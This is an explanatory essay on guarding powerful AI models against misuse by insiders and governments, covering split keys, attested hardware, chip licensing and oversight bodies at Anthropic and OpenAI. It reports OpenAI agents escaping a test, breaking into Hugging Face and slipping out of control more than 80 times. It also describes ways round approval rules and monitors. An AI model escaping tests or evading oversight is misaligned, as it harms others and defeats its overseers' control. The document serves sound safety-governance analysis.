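Requiring approval from several of the developer's staff does little to stop the employee in order (a), because the developer has already given the security firm an unrestricted model. Requiring approval to add a target would help far more. If the firm's agent can't connect to the party's server until the party agrees, the agent can't start an attack, even if the employee's manager is complicit. If a colleague at the firm can approve the target instead, the rule stops only an employee who acts alone. Neither version prevents the employee from using the model's advice to attack by hand.

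This safeguard best suits the engineer in order (b), who can no longer act alone and whose request leaves a record naming both the engineer and the approver. How much it helps depends on who picks the approver and whether the engineer can get around the approval step, for example by using a backup copy of the weights. The NSA's experience suggests that a developer will need years and outside auditors to close such routes.

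Under the rule, the chief executive in order (c) must involve more people. But if the keyholders are all employees, the chief executive can appoint loyal ones, declare an emergency, or instruct staff to change the rule from 3 of 5 to 1 of 5. The chance of common control is then much higher than the 0.5% in the calculation. A keyholder outside the company changes this only if the others can't approve a use without them. In a 3-of-5 rule with one outsider, the four employees can supply all three approvals.

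A government that gives order (d) can pressure every keyholder within its reach, inside or outside the company. It can threaten them all with the same law at the same time, so they are not independent checks on the order, even if they have different employers. The government could also obtain the model and write its own approval rule for its staff. That rule might resemble the US nuclear system, in which the president needs nobody's consent to give the order and two officers carry it out.

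## Split keys and hardware locks

An administrator can change or bypass an approval rule that runs as ordinary software, but cryptography can prevent much of this. The developer can encrypt the model weights and split the key among five keyholders so that nobody can use the encrypted file until three of them contribute. An administrator cannot remove this requirement by changing settings.

### Dividing a key into shares

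The obvious way to divide a key, cutting it into pieces, works badly. If three people each hold four digits of a 12-digit code, any two of them need at most 10,000 guesses to find the rest. A longer code would prevent guessing, but losing one piece would then make the whole code useless.

Padlocks are an impractical way to require that several people be present. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are there. They would need 462 padlocks, one for each possible group of five that must be unable to open it, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

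Shamir's solution relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not. Suppose a developer wants any two of three keyholders to be able to recover the number 7. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which works like a clock with the hours 0 to 10, so that 13 becomes 2. The developer picks a random slope, in this case 3, and gets the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. Each keyholder receives the value at another point:

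- Keyholder 1 gets 7 + 3 = 10.
- Keyholder 2 gets 7 + 6 = 13, which is 2.
- Keyholder 3 gets 7 + 9 = 16, which is 5.

The developer then deletes the 7 and the 3.

If keyholders 1 and 3 meet, they can see that the line goes from 10 to 5 in two steps. That is a change of −5, or 6 modulo 11, so each step adds 3. Going back one step from 10 gives the secret, 7.

Without another share, keyholder 1 knows only that the line has the value 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10, and if it were 4, the slope would be 6. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the developer chose the slope at random, so the share does not make any secret more likely than another. A faster computer would therefore not help keyholder 1.

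A real key is far too long to guess, and the developer replaces 11 with a prime number larger than the key. For a 3-of-5 rule, the developer uses a random parabola instead of a line, because determining a parabola takes three points. Two keyholders can then lose their shares without locking everyone out, and a thief who steals two shares learns nothing about the key.

The developer can also replace the shares without changing the secret. With a new slope of 5, the three shares become 1, 6 and 0. A thief who combines keyholder 1's old share with keyholder 2's new one gets 3 instead of 7. If the developer replaces the shares regularly and the keyholders delete the old ones, a thief has to steal enough shares between one replacement and the next.

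The method enforces whatever division of power its designer chooses, even a very unequal one. Shamir describes a company that gives its president three shares, each vice-president two and every other executive one. If a signature requires three shares, the president can sign alone. So outsiders who hear that a developer requires three shares should ask how many the chief executive has.

### Signing without assembling the key

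When keyholders combine their shares to rebuild a key, the whole key exists in one place, and whoever controls that place may be able to copy it. In Shamir's example, executives insert magnetic cards into a machine that rebuilds the company's key, signs a cheque and then destroys the key. Anyone who tampered with the machine could keep the key and sign cheques alone from then on.

A digital signature is a number that only the owner of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check. With a threshold signature, each keyholder uses their own share of the key to compute part of the signature, and the parts combine into a valid signature without anyone assembling the whole key.

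The earlier line shows how this is possible. On any straight line, the value at 0 is twice the value at 1 minus the value at 2, so the key equals twice keyholder 1's share minus keyholder 2's. Suppose the message is 4 and the signature is the key times the message, 7 × 4 = 28, which is 6 modulo 11. Keyholder 1 computes 2 × 10 × 4 = 80, which is 3 modulo 11. Keyholder 2 computes −2 × 4 = −8, which is also 3 modulo 11. Adding the two parts gives the correct signature, 6.

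In this toy version, anyone could divide the signature by 4 and find the key. Real schemes do the same sum with quantities that nobody knows how to divide in this way.

Companies that look after cryptocurrency already divide keys like this. Ripple says its custody service can request signatures from a cluster of computers that jointly hold a key, and never sees the key. The finished signature usually doesn't show which keyholders took part, so a developer that wants to know who approved a request needs a separate record. Splitting a key also doesn't stop keyholders from signing a request that a false display has disguised, as happened at Bybit.

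### From encrypted weights to a running model

Dividing the key protects a stored model, but a chip normally has to decrypt the weights to run it. On an ordinary server, an administrator could then copy the decrypted weights from memory. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip whose memory even the server's operating system cannot read.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to run a model inside secure hardware. In its main design, a key service releases the decryption key once the chip has attested that it is running approved software. This design does not include approval by several people, but the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for it. Two people would have to authorize operations on the most sensitive weights, with the rule enforced by either approval software or a divided key.

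Combining the two ideas gives the following procedure:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, divides the key among the keyholders and deletes every unencrypted copy.
2. Programmers write the software that will load the model. Outsiders inspect it, and the keyholders record its hash.
3. The data-centre operator starts this software in a protected environment.
4. The chip hashes the software and signs the result. The attestation also contains a new public key from the environment and a random number from the keyholders, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation.
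5. Each keyholder checks the attestation and the request. Those who approve encrypt their shares so that only this environment can read them.
6. Once three shares arrive, the environment rebuilds the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model.

The hash has to cover more than the program that loads the weights. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) makes this point about a system in which a customer and the owner of a private add-on to a model separately approve the environment. The public parts of the model and its settings also need approval because they affect the answers. For a powerful AI tool, the hash should include the misuse filters and standing instructions. If an engineer removed a filter, the hash would change and the keyholders would not release their shares.

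Attestation can also make records more reliable. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes an environment that signs hashes of the weights, the policy in force, the input and the output. An investigator who had an exploit from the attack on the opposition party could use such a record to check whether the unrestricted model had produced it.

A protected environment could also help outside evaluators. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the developer sends it an encrypted model and the auditor sends it encrypted tests. It runs the tests on the model and releases only a combined result, so the auditor never needs the weights and the developer never sees the test questions.

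### Who has to be trusted

The procedure spreads trust among several parties, but not evenly.

| Party | What the others rely on it to do | What it could do if corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's training staff | Delete unencrypted copies | Keep one |
| Author of the approved software | Write code that never leaks the weights | Hide a way to export them |
| Chip maker | Isolate memory and sign truthful attestations | Vouch for software that is not running |
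| Data-centre operator | Keep the machines running and guarded | Switch them off or attack the hardware |
| Keyholders | Refuse abusive requests | Approve one together |

Under a 3-of-5 rule, three keyholders must be corrupt for the tool to be abused, but a single corrupt software author or chip maker may be enough. Adding keyholders does not reduce that second risk.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting everyone involved inspect the software author's source code, then building the program in a way that others can reproduce exactly. If each party compiles the same code and gets the same hash, nobody has added a back door during compilation, though inspectors could still miss one in the source code.

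The chip maker is harder to check, and it may also run the service that verifies attestations. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the AI company's encrypted service can run on Intel chips and uses Intel's verification service. Having another organization verify the attestations would reduce this dependence, but its checks could not detect a flaw the chip maker had built into the hardware.

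The data-centre operator needs to be trusted the least. According to Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, the operator's administrators cannot read the weights or the memory in normal operation, but they can still cut the power or refuse to start the model.

### Computing without decrypting the weights

Two cryptographic methods avoid decrypting the weights. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer. Secure multi-party computation splits each number into parts held by different computers.

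For example, suppose a model has to multiply a secret weight, 7, by an input, 5, again modulo 11. The developer randomly splits the 7 into 3 and 4 and gives one part to each of two servers. One server computes 3 × 5 = 15, which reduces to 4, and the other computes 4 × 5 = 20, which reduces to 9. These results add up to 13, which reduces to 2, just as 7 × 5 = 35 does, so the servers produce the right answer without either one learning the weight.

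Splitting a model's weights across servers run by independent organizations would suit multi-party authorization well. Each organization could block any single answer, and no chip would ever hold the complete weights. The organizations would still have to resist combining their parts.

The obstacle is speed, because a model also has to compare numbers, for example to replace negative values with zero, and the servers must exchange messages each time. PUMA, a system from 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, a small model. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take almost 42 hours. Later systems are faster, but frontier models are far larger than LLaMA-7B.

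Pattern Labs and Anthropic concluded in June 2025 that homomorphic encryption was not yet mature enough to run AI models at the necessary scale and speed. Even proving which model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights, is slow. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude. If a proof made a model a thousand times slower, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take nearly three hours.

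### Chips that need permission to run

Encrypting the weights does not restrict someone who trains a new model or downloads an open one. Some researchers therefore want chips to enforce rules on any model that runs on them.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a proposed licence that lets a chip perform a set number of operations, after which the chip stops or slows down until its owner gets a new licence. Someone who stole the chip would eventually need a new licence to keep using it at full speed.

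*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a version designed to survive physical tampering. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling something essential, such as an addition circuit or a switch that directs data. A block has no allowance when the chip powers on. It sends out a random number and adds to its allowance if it receives a licence signed for exactly that number. Every operation reduces the allowance, and the block stops its part of the chip when none is left.

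To unlock such a chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of its blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Petrie estimates that each block would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, only 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Whoever holds the licensing key could shut down chips used by a hospital as easily as chips used by a terrorist. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the key, and making licences last for days so that a broken connection doesn't stop the chips at once. The keyholders also need backups, because if an attacker destroyed every copy of the key, no chip could get a new licence.

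*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious device called a flexHEG. It would seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can inspect everything entering and leaving the chip. The second processor could verify, for example, that a company's training run had used less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure.

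The chip could also enforce rules, and several countries might have to sign any change to them. It would disable itself if its owner did not install the current rules regularly, for example every three months. Countries could require joint approval for large training runs, which would amount to a k-of-n rule with governments as the keyholders.

Petrie and colleagues admit that a worldwide system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse". They reply that a rule needing the consent of several major states would be hard to use for one state's political goals, and that devices which only verify claims would give governments no new power to coerce anyone. This is fairly convincing for rivals such as the United States and China, which would watch each other closely, but less convincing when several of the governments dislike the same dissident.

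A flexHEG would also do little to stop the break-in at the opposition party, because a chip cannot distinguish an attacker's search for flaws from a defender's, as Petrie and colleagues accept. Petrie's off-switch would not help much either, since it is meant to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, and the search may need only one server.

### What exists and what is still a design

The large cloud companies already sell protected environments, and Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics chip to support one, according to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025). The chip-level rules are much further from use.

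| Safeguard | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Secret sharing and threshold signatures | In commercial use for valuable keys |
| Protected environments on AI chips | On sale |
| Releasing a model's key only after attestation | Possible with current products |
| Requiring several approvals as well | In a draft standard; no frontier developer appears to have announced it for its weights |
| Running large models on encrypted or divided weights | Research, too slow for normal use |
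| Embedded off-switches and flexHEGs | Designs |

New chips take years to design and manufacture, and replacing the ones already in use takes years more. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that it might be faster to modify the network card that connects a chip to other machines. Companies other than the chip maker might be able to do this.

Experts disagree widely about how long the more secure versions would take. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates for hardware that rival states could use to check on each other. Optimists expect production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible.

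### Copies, updates and physical attacks

Divided keys protect only the encrypted file. An engineer who copied the weights before encryption can run them anywhere without sending the keyholders a request. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup could also let someone bypass the keyholders. They suggest destroying the unencrypted copies or training the model inside a protected environment, so that even its owner never has direct access to the weights.

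A developer may be reluctant to go that far, because if three of the five keyholders lost their shares, the company would lose a model that cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. Keeping an unencrypted copy in a safe would protect against that loss, but anyone who could open the safe could bypass the keyholders.

Anyone with the power to approve new software effectively holds a master key, because they can approve a version that exports the weights or ignores the filters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise point out that anyone allowed to edit a key service's rules for releasing a key can decrypt the model, and that a thief who took over such a person's account could do it with a simple edit.

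An update should need the same approvals as a change to the approval rule. The keyholders also have to withdraw approval from old versions. Otherwise, an attacker could run one that has a known flaw and use it to get at the weights.

In 2025, researchers demonstrated physical attacks that defeated widely used protected environments. Chip makers had not promised to stop such attacks. Nvidia lists physical attacks among the threats its design does not cover, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* notes that commercial products generally do not cover them either.

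The draft standard would protect the building as well as the chip. It would require at least two authorized people in the most sensitive areas, tamper protection for the parts of the chip that handle unencrypted data, and a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Petrie and colleagues would have the enclosure erase its secrets if anyone tried to open it.

These measures make sense in a developer's own data centre, where an attacker first has to get in, but they are harder to enforce when the customer owns the building. Nvidia proposes that developers deliver closed models in encrypted form to customers' premises, which would let a bank, for example, keep its data on site. But if the customer is an intelligence agency, the people guarding the chip may themselves want to open it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current protected environments unlikely to withstand every attack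 a state could mount.

### The four test orders with a divided key

Splitting the key does not stop the employee of the security firm in order (a), because the keyholders have already let the firm use the unrestricted model. If the approved software requires a signature from the owner of each new target, nobody at the firm can remove this check without changing the software's hash. However, the employee can still attack by hand.

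A divided key protects against the engineer in order (b) better than any safeguard so far. An engineer who copies the encrypted file can't use it, and one who changes the software or its filters won't receive the key shares. The remaining danger comes from engineers who handle unencrypted weights during training or who write the approved software. A developer should therefore make sure that nobody does either job alone.

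A split key can also stop the chief executive in order (c), if the other keyholders are independent, updates need their approval and no unencrypted copy exists. The chief executive can dismiss an administrator who refuses to change a setting, but cannot make a computer decrypt a file without enough shares. However, the chief executive usually decides whether to adopt the scheme and who receives the shares, so one who plans ahead could keep an unencrypted copy or leave the next model out of the scheme.

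A government that gives order (d) can pressure the keyholders, the software author and the chip maker, and it may be able to seize the machines. A 3-of-5 rule withstands pressure on the keyholders only if at least three of them are beyond the government's reach. Even then, the government could get around them by forcing the chip maker to sign a false attestation.

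## Dividing authority among institutions

Cryptography can stop one person from using a key alone, but people still have to appoint the keyholders, decide which uses they may approve, and check afterwards whether they followed the rules. In an ordinary AI company, the same management controls all three, so a chief executive can get around most safeguards.

The remedy is to have different organizations set the rules, hold the keys and check the records. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose borrowing the separation of powers from constitutional law for AI governance, though their reason is that they think some AI systems have themselves become centres of power.

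Such a division is hard to put into practice. Whether it works depends on who appoints each body's members, what they can veto, what evidence they see and who can dismiss them. For example, a safety board that can halt any release will rarely do so if the chief executive decides what evidence it sees.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits, but they have wide freedom in how they do this. Anthropic therefore added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes as an independent body of five trustees insulated from financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove directors.

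The trustees' power to elect directors was designed to grow over time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that they would at first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three. The trustees used this power in May 2025 to appoint Netflix's co-founder, Reed Hastings, according to *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (Advanced Television, 2025).

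Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows how the trust's power compares with that of the company's seven co-founders. The founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote on how to use this block, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, can't direct it alone. The trust elects a majority of the board, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that it has no direct power to dismiss Amodei. It would have to elect directors willing to do so.

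Dividing authority among institutions may be harder than it sounds. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes Anthropic's seven-member board. The company's public benefit trust elects three directors alone, and the shareholders elect three others. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove this director without the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. Other press summaries of the filing don't mention this condition. If it is correct, the trust alone can fill only three of the four seats needed for a majority, and the founders have a veto over the fourth. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is putting Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee.

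The trust's own members are better protected. Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", so the chief executive can't simply replace them. But a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic argues that such a failsafe is needed because the trustees could also go wrong. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also thinks its members look better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety.

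### OpenAI's foundation and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a company to raise money. Since a reorganization in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has had the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. A safety and security committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model even if the company's own rules would allow it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated several of these terms. One term keeps the committee's chair off the company's board, although the chair may observe board meetings.

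This arrangement is formally stronger than Anthropic's because the committee can veto releases directly. But a chief executive who wanted to secretly search an opposition party's computers would not need to release anything. The foundation and the company also share most of their directors, so the company's board largely oversees itself.

OpenAI's board had even clearer authority in November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025), they accused him of not being consistently candid with the board. Investors had no vote, but Microsoft, the largest investor, offered Altman and his colleagues jobs, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned after five days, and several directors who had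 opposed him left the board.

The staff may have corrected a rash decision, since the directors gave them little explanation for it. That would make this a case of many people checking a few. But a chief executive who really had abused a model could call on the same loyalty, particularly if employees expected to lose a lot of money. Altman's employees were about to sell some of their shares when the board acted. The board could dismiss him but had no evidence ready to persuade the people whose work the company depended on. A trust or foundation that wants to remove a chief executive needs someone to supply such evidence.

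### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. If Accenture angered Anthropic, it could lose the joint business as well as the evaluation contract.

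METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, is a more independent choice. Six of its researchers now have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. They can assess the company's incidents and practices as well as its models. Anthropic has given up the right to block publication, but it can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

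METR has already shown that it will contradict Anthropic. In May 2026, it reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey of staff (METR, 2026). But the limits on redaction leave Anthropic a good deal of room to redact. METR later published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it admitted that the public version left out some of the findings that most shaped its view of the risk (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so readers couldn't check all of the reasons for its conclusions.

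OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November 2026, it signed agreements with METR and three other groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers.
- Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests.
- METR will study OpenAI's largest current training run and, later, its monitoring.
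- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI often approves the teams' members and chooses which staff they may talk to. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but it can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

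Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC article that Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reprints. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, an engineer told to search the opposition party's server may now hesitate to mention it to an evaluator.

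Most of this work also concerns models that act against everyone's wishes, so an evaluator has no particular reason to investigate a model that carried out the chief executive's order. Evaluators could, with little extra effort, also ask who used the unrestricted models and why. METR's brief at Anthropic seems broad enough to include this question.

### The White House accord, audit laws and a lawsuit

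On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord with President Trump that calls for internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board safety committee. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of fulfilling the accord. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It does not specify how companies should pay auditors or what auditors may see, so a company can choose its own auditor and limit what the audit covers.

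A law can settle such questions. Illinois has an audit law, SB 315. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI would like Congress to copy it into federal law, along with the California and New York acts. OpenAI also supports two California bills, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. How much such laws constrain a chief executive depends mostly on whether the developer can dismiss an auditor who finds a problem and whether anyone outside the company receives the full report.

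A state attorney general can act without being hired by the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a subpoena for information in October and sued OpenAI in November. He claims that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. No court has ruled on the claims.

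Under the suit, each defendant could owe up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each could owe up to $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court order to change how OpenAI tests models would matter much more. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, which is supposed to oversee the company.

| Body | Who chooses it | What it can block | What it sees | Who can remove or weaken it |
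|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Nothing directly; it elects directors | What the company shares | A large majority of stockholders |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The foundation's board | Releases of models | The company's safety processes | The foundation's board |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR | Nothing | Roughly what risk staff see | Anthropic, by ending the arrangement |
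| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI and each group | Nothing | Agreed models, data and staff | OpenAI, by not renewing |
| Auditor under the accord | The developer | Nothing | What the developer agrees to | The developer |
| California's attorney general | Voters | Nothing without a court | What a subpoena obtains | Voters |

None of the bodies in the table could stop an individual search before it started. They could find out about it, make it public, sue over it or replace the people responsible. To prevent it, one of them would have to hold a key required to run the model.

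### Sharing control between states

All of these bodies operate in the United States, and so does every company they oversee. Some researchers want to bring in other governments.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites. It would help countries adopt common rules for large training runs and would monitor whether they comply. Only countries that complied could import the most advanced chips. He also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project with companies. He argues that this could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by a technology giant or a single state.

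The threat to withhold chips could work because few companies can make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 for the goods on the nuclear export list. He expects these institutions to take years or decades to build, while Davidson and colleagues worry about a lead of only a few months.

A joint project would need a way to decide who may use the model. Intelsat, an organization that countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, offers a precedent. Members voted according to their investment. Comsat, the American member, began with about 61% of the votes, but important decisions also needed at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. The United States could therefore block any decision but couldn't make important ones alone.

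Permanent rules followed in 1973. They capped any member at 40% of the votes and required a decision to have the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their share. If the United States had 40%, the other members couldn't reach two-thirds without it, but they could still overrule it if they were nearly unanimous. This gave small members some protection and still left the largest member a reason to join.

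A voting rule like this would suit a joint AI project. Partners could require, for example, that two other members consent before anyone uses an unrestricted model against targets in a member country. The American president would then need foreign consent to use the project's model against an opposition party. However, a powerful AI tool is much more valuable than satellite bandwidth, and the votes would provide little protection if one country had the weights and the data centre on its soil.

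The Quebec Agreement of 1943, which Davidson and colleagues mention, shows the problem. The United States and Britain promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945, a month before Hiroshima. In 1946, Congress cut off most of Britain's access to nuclear information, and in January 1948 Britain gave up the veto. By then it had little to bargain with, because the bombs, the factories and the knowledge to run them were in America.

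Allies might have more bargaining power this time. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. That gives them leverage over the next generation of computers, but not over a model that already runs on existing ones.

A joint project would also merge developers that now compete. Davidson and colleagues warn that a single project could raise the risk of a coup, because nobody else would know enough to check its models for hidden loyalties and the army would have only one AI supplier. If governments centralize anyway, the researchers want legislators, courts and ideally allies to oversee the project, and several organizations to sell access to its models.

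### Several suppliers and shared capabilities

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems, especially military ones, from several independent providers. A chief executive who secretly made their company's robots loyal to them would then control only part of the force, and another company's systems could watch for odd behaviour. Davidson and colleagues also want a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

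Under the proposal, access to dangerous capabilities would also be shared, but with different people for each capability. People who secure critical systems would get hacking tools first, and several organizations would monitor whether they use the tools to repair flaws or exploit them. Employees and auditors would share access to AI that does AI research. AI that gives political strategy advice would normally be widely available, and representatives of every political party should have it even when the public does not.

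If the opposition party's security staff had the same vulnerability-finding model as the government, they could repair the mail server before anyone attacked it. This protection doesn't depend on a keyholder refusing an order or an auditor noticing one. It works only for flaws that the party can fix before an attacker uses them, and a party with three computer staff may need outside help.

Buying from several companies protects the government from a disloyal supplier, but it doesn't protect the public from an official who wants an abusive search, because the official needs only one supplier to agree. If each supplier independently has a 20% chance of complying, the chance that at least one of four complies is 1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 59%. If all four had to agree, the chance would be 0.16%.

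The number of institutions matters less than how they connect. Dividing authority makes abuse harder if every institution has to consent, but easier if any one of them can authorize use alone. Institutions that share access should therefore share monitoring too. If four agencies each run the model on their own servers, someone could misuse it in any of four places, but if all four use one logged service, they can see one another's work.

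### What control of appointments can do

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a test of whether divided authority can survive a government that doesn't want it. Congress created the board to oversee counterterrorism programmes, including surveillance under Section 702. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's approval. No more than three may belong to the same party, and three are needed for a quorum.

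In January 2025, the White House dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. One seat was already vacant, so only one member, a Republican, remained, and the board could no longer open new investigations or issue reports in its own name. The president was able to do this without winning over a majority or changing the law.

Two of the dismissed members sued. In May 2025, a federal judge ruled that their removal was unlawful, because members who could be dismissed at will couldn't do the independent work Congress had given them. An appeals court suspended the ruling in July, so the two remained out of office while the case continued. The statute didn't say whether the president could remove members without cause. The rules for an AI oversight body should state explicitly whether its members can be removed without cause, though American courts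 have recently become more willing to let presidents dismiss officials even when the law restricts it.

The power to dismiss seems to matter more than the power to appoint. In 1974, the Supreme Court voted 8 to 0 to order President Nixon to hand over his tapes. Three of the eight justices were his appointees, but he had no power to remove them.

An oversight body is harder to disable by dismissing its members if the dangerous action needs its consent. When a watchdog that can only monitor loses its quorum, the people it watches can carry on unobserved. But if a model needs the approval of three out of five outside keyholders to run, and the president dismisses three of them, the model can't run until the president appoints replacements. That takes time and attracts attention if another branch of government must confirm the replacements. It also helps if different institutions fill the seats,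 such as courts, both parties in the legislature and an allied government.

### The case against many vetoes

A system that requires every institution's approval can also block useful work. If each institution wrongly refuses or answers too late on 5% of legitimate requests, independently of the others, 23% of those requests will be blocked when five institutions must approve, and 40% when ten must. A defender who needs to act quickly might be better off with an older model that requires no approval.

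Outsiders can also gain control of a veto. From 1652, a single deputy could end a session of the Polish parliament and cancel everything it had passed, and neighbouring powers bribed deputies to do so. A foreign state that wanted to keep an American hacking model away from American defenders might find it easier to influence one of ten keyholders than to steal the model.

Another objection is that dividing authority lets everyone involved blame somebody else. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six government AI systems, including licence-plate cameras in the United States and a policing platform in China. In the fragmented systems, responsibility was spread so widely among developers, officials and users that abuses became entrenched. The paper also describes "symbolic safeguards", procedures that exist but that nobody really enforces. There is a serious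 risk that audits become one of these when auditors see only what a company selects. However, centralized systems under executive control often escaped formal oversight altogether, so the comparison doesn't support concentrating power. A better response is to name one body that must answer for each decision and to publish who approved what.

Competition is the hardest objection to meet. A developer that waits for five approvals may lose to one that needs none, leaving the careful institutions in control of the weaker model. In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow its progress only if the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its research. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, asks in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* whether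 companies will rethink their guardrails as competition from Chinese open-source models grows.

These drawbacks vary greatly between actions. An evaluator who reads logs delays nobody, so a company can have several. Vetoes are practical if they cover only the few rare, dangerous actions suited to approval by several people, such as exporting weights. Most proposals that remain workable despite the objections have many observers and few vetoes.

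### The four test orders among several institutions

Trusts, auditors and attorneys general will not notice the employee in order (a), because the employee's request is one of thousands from an approved firm. An auditor might persuade the developer to approve fewer firms or watch them more closely. The most useful measure here is to give the opposition party's own defenders access to the model.

Outside evaluators could help against the engineer in order (b), who has no influence over them. In October 2026, METR reported that two researchers spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring of AI agents and found new weaknesses. A similar test of the controls on staff might reveal a route in time for it to be closed before the engineer used it. An evaluator would notice the search itself in time only by luck.

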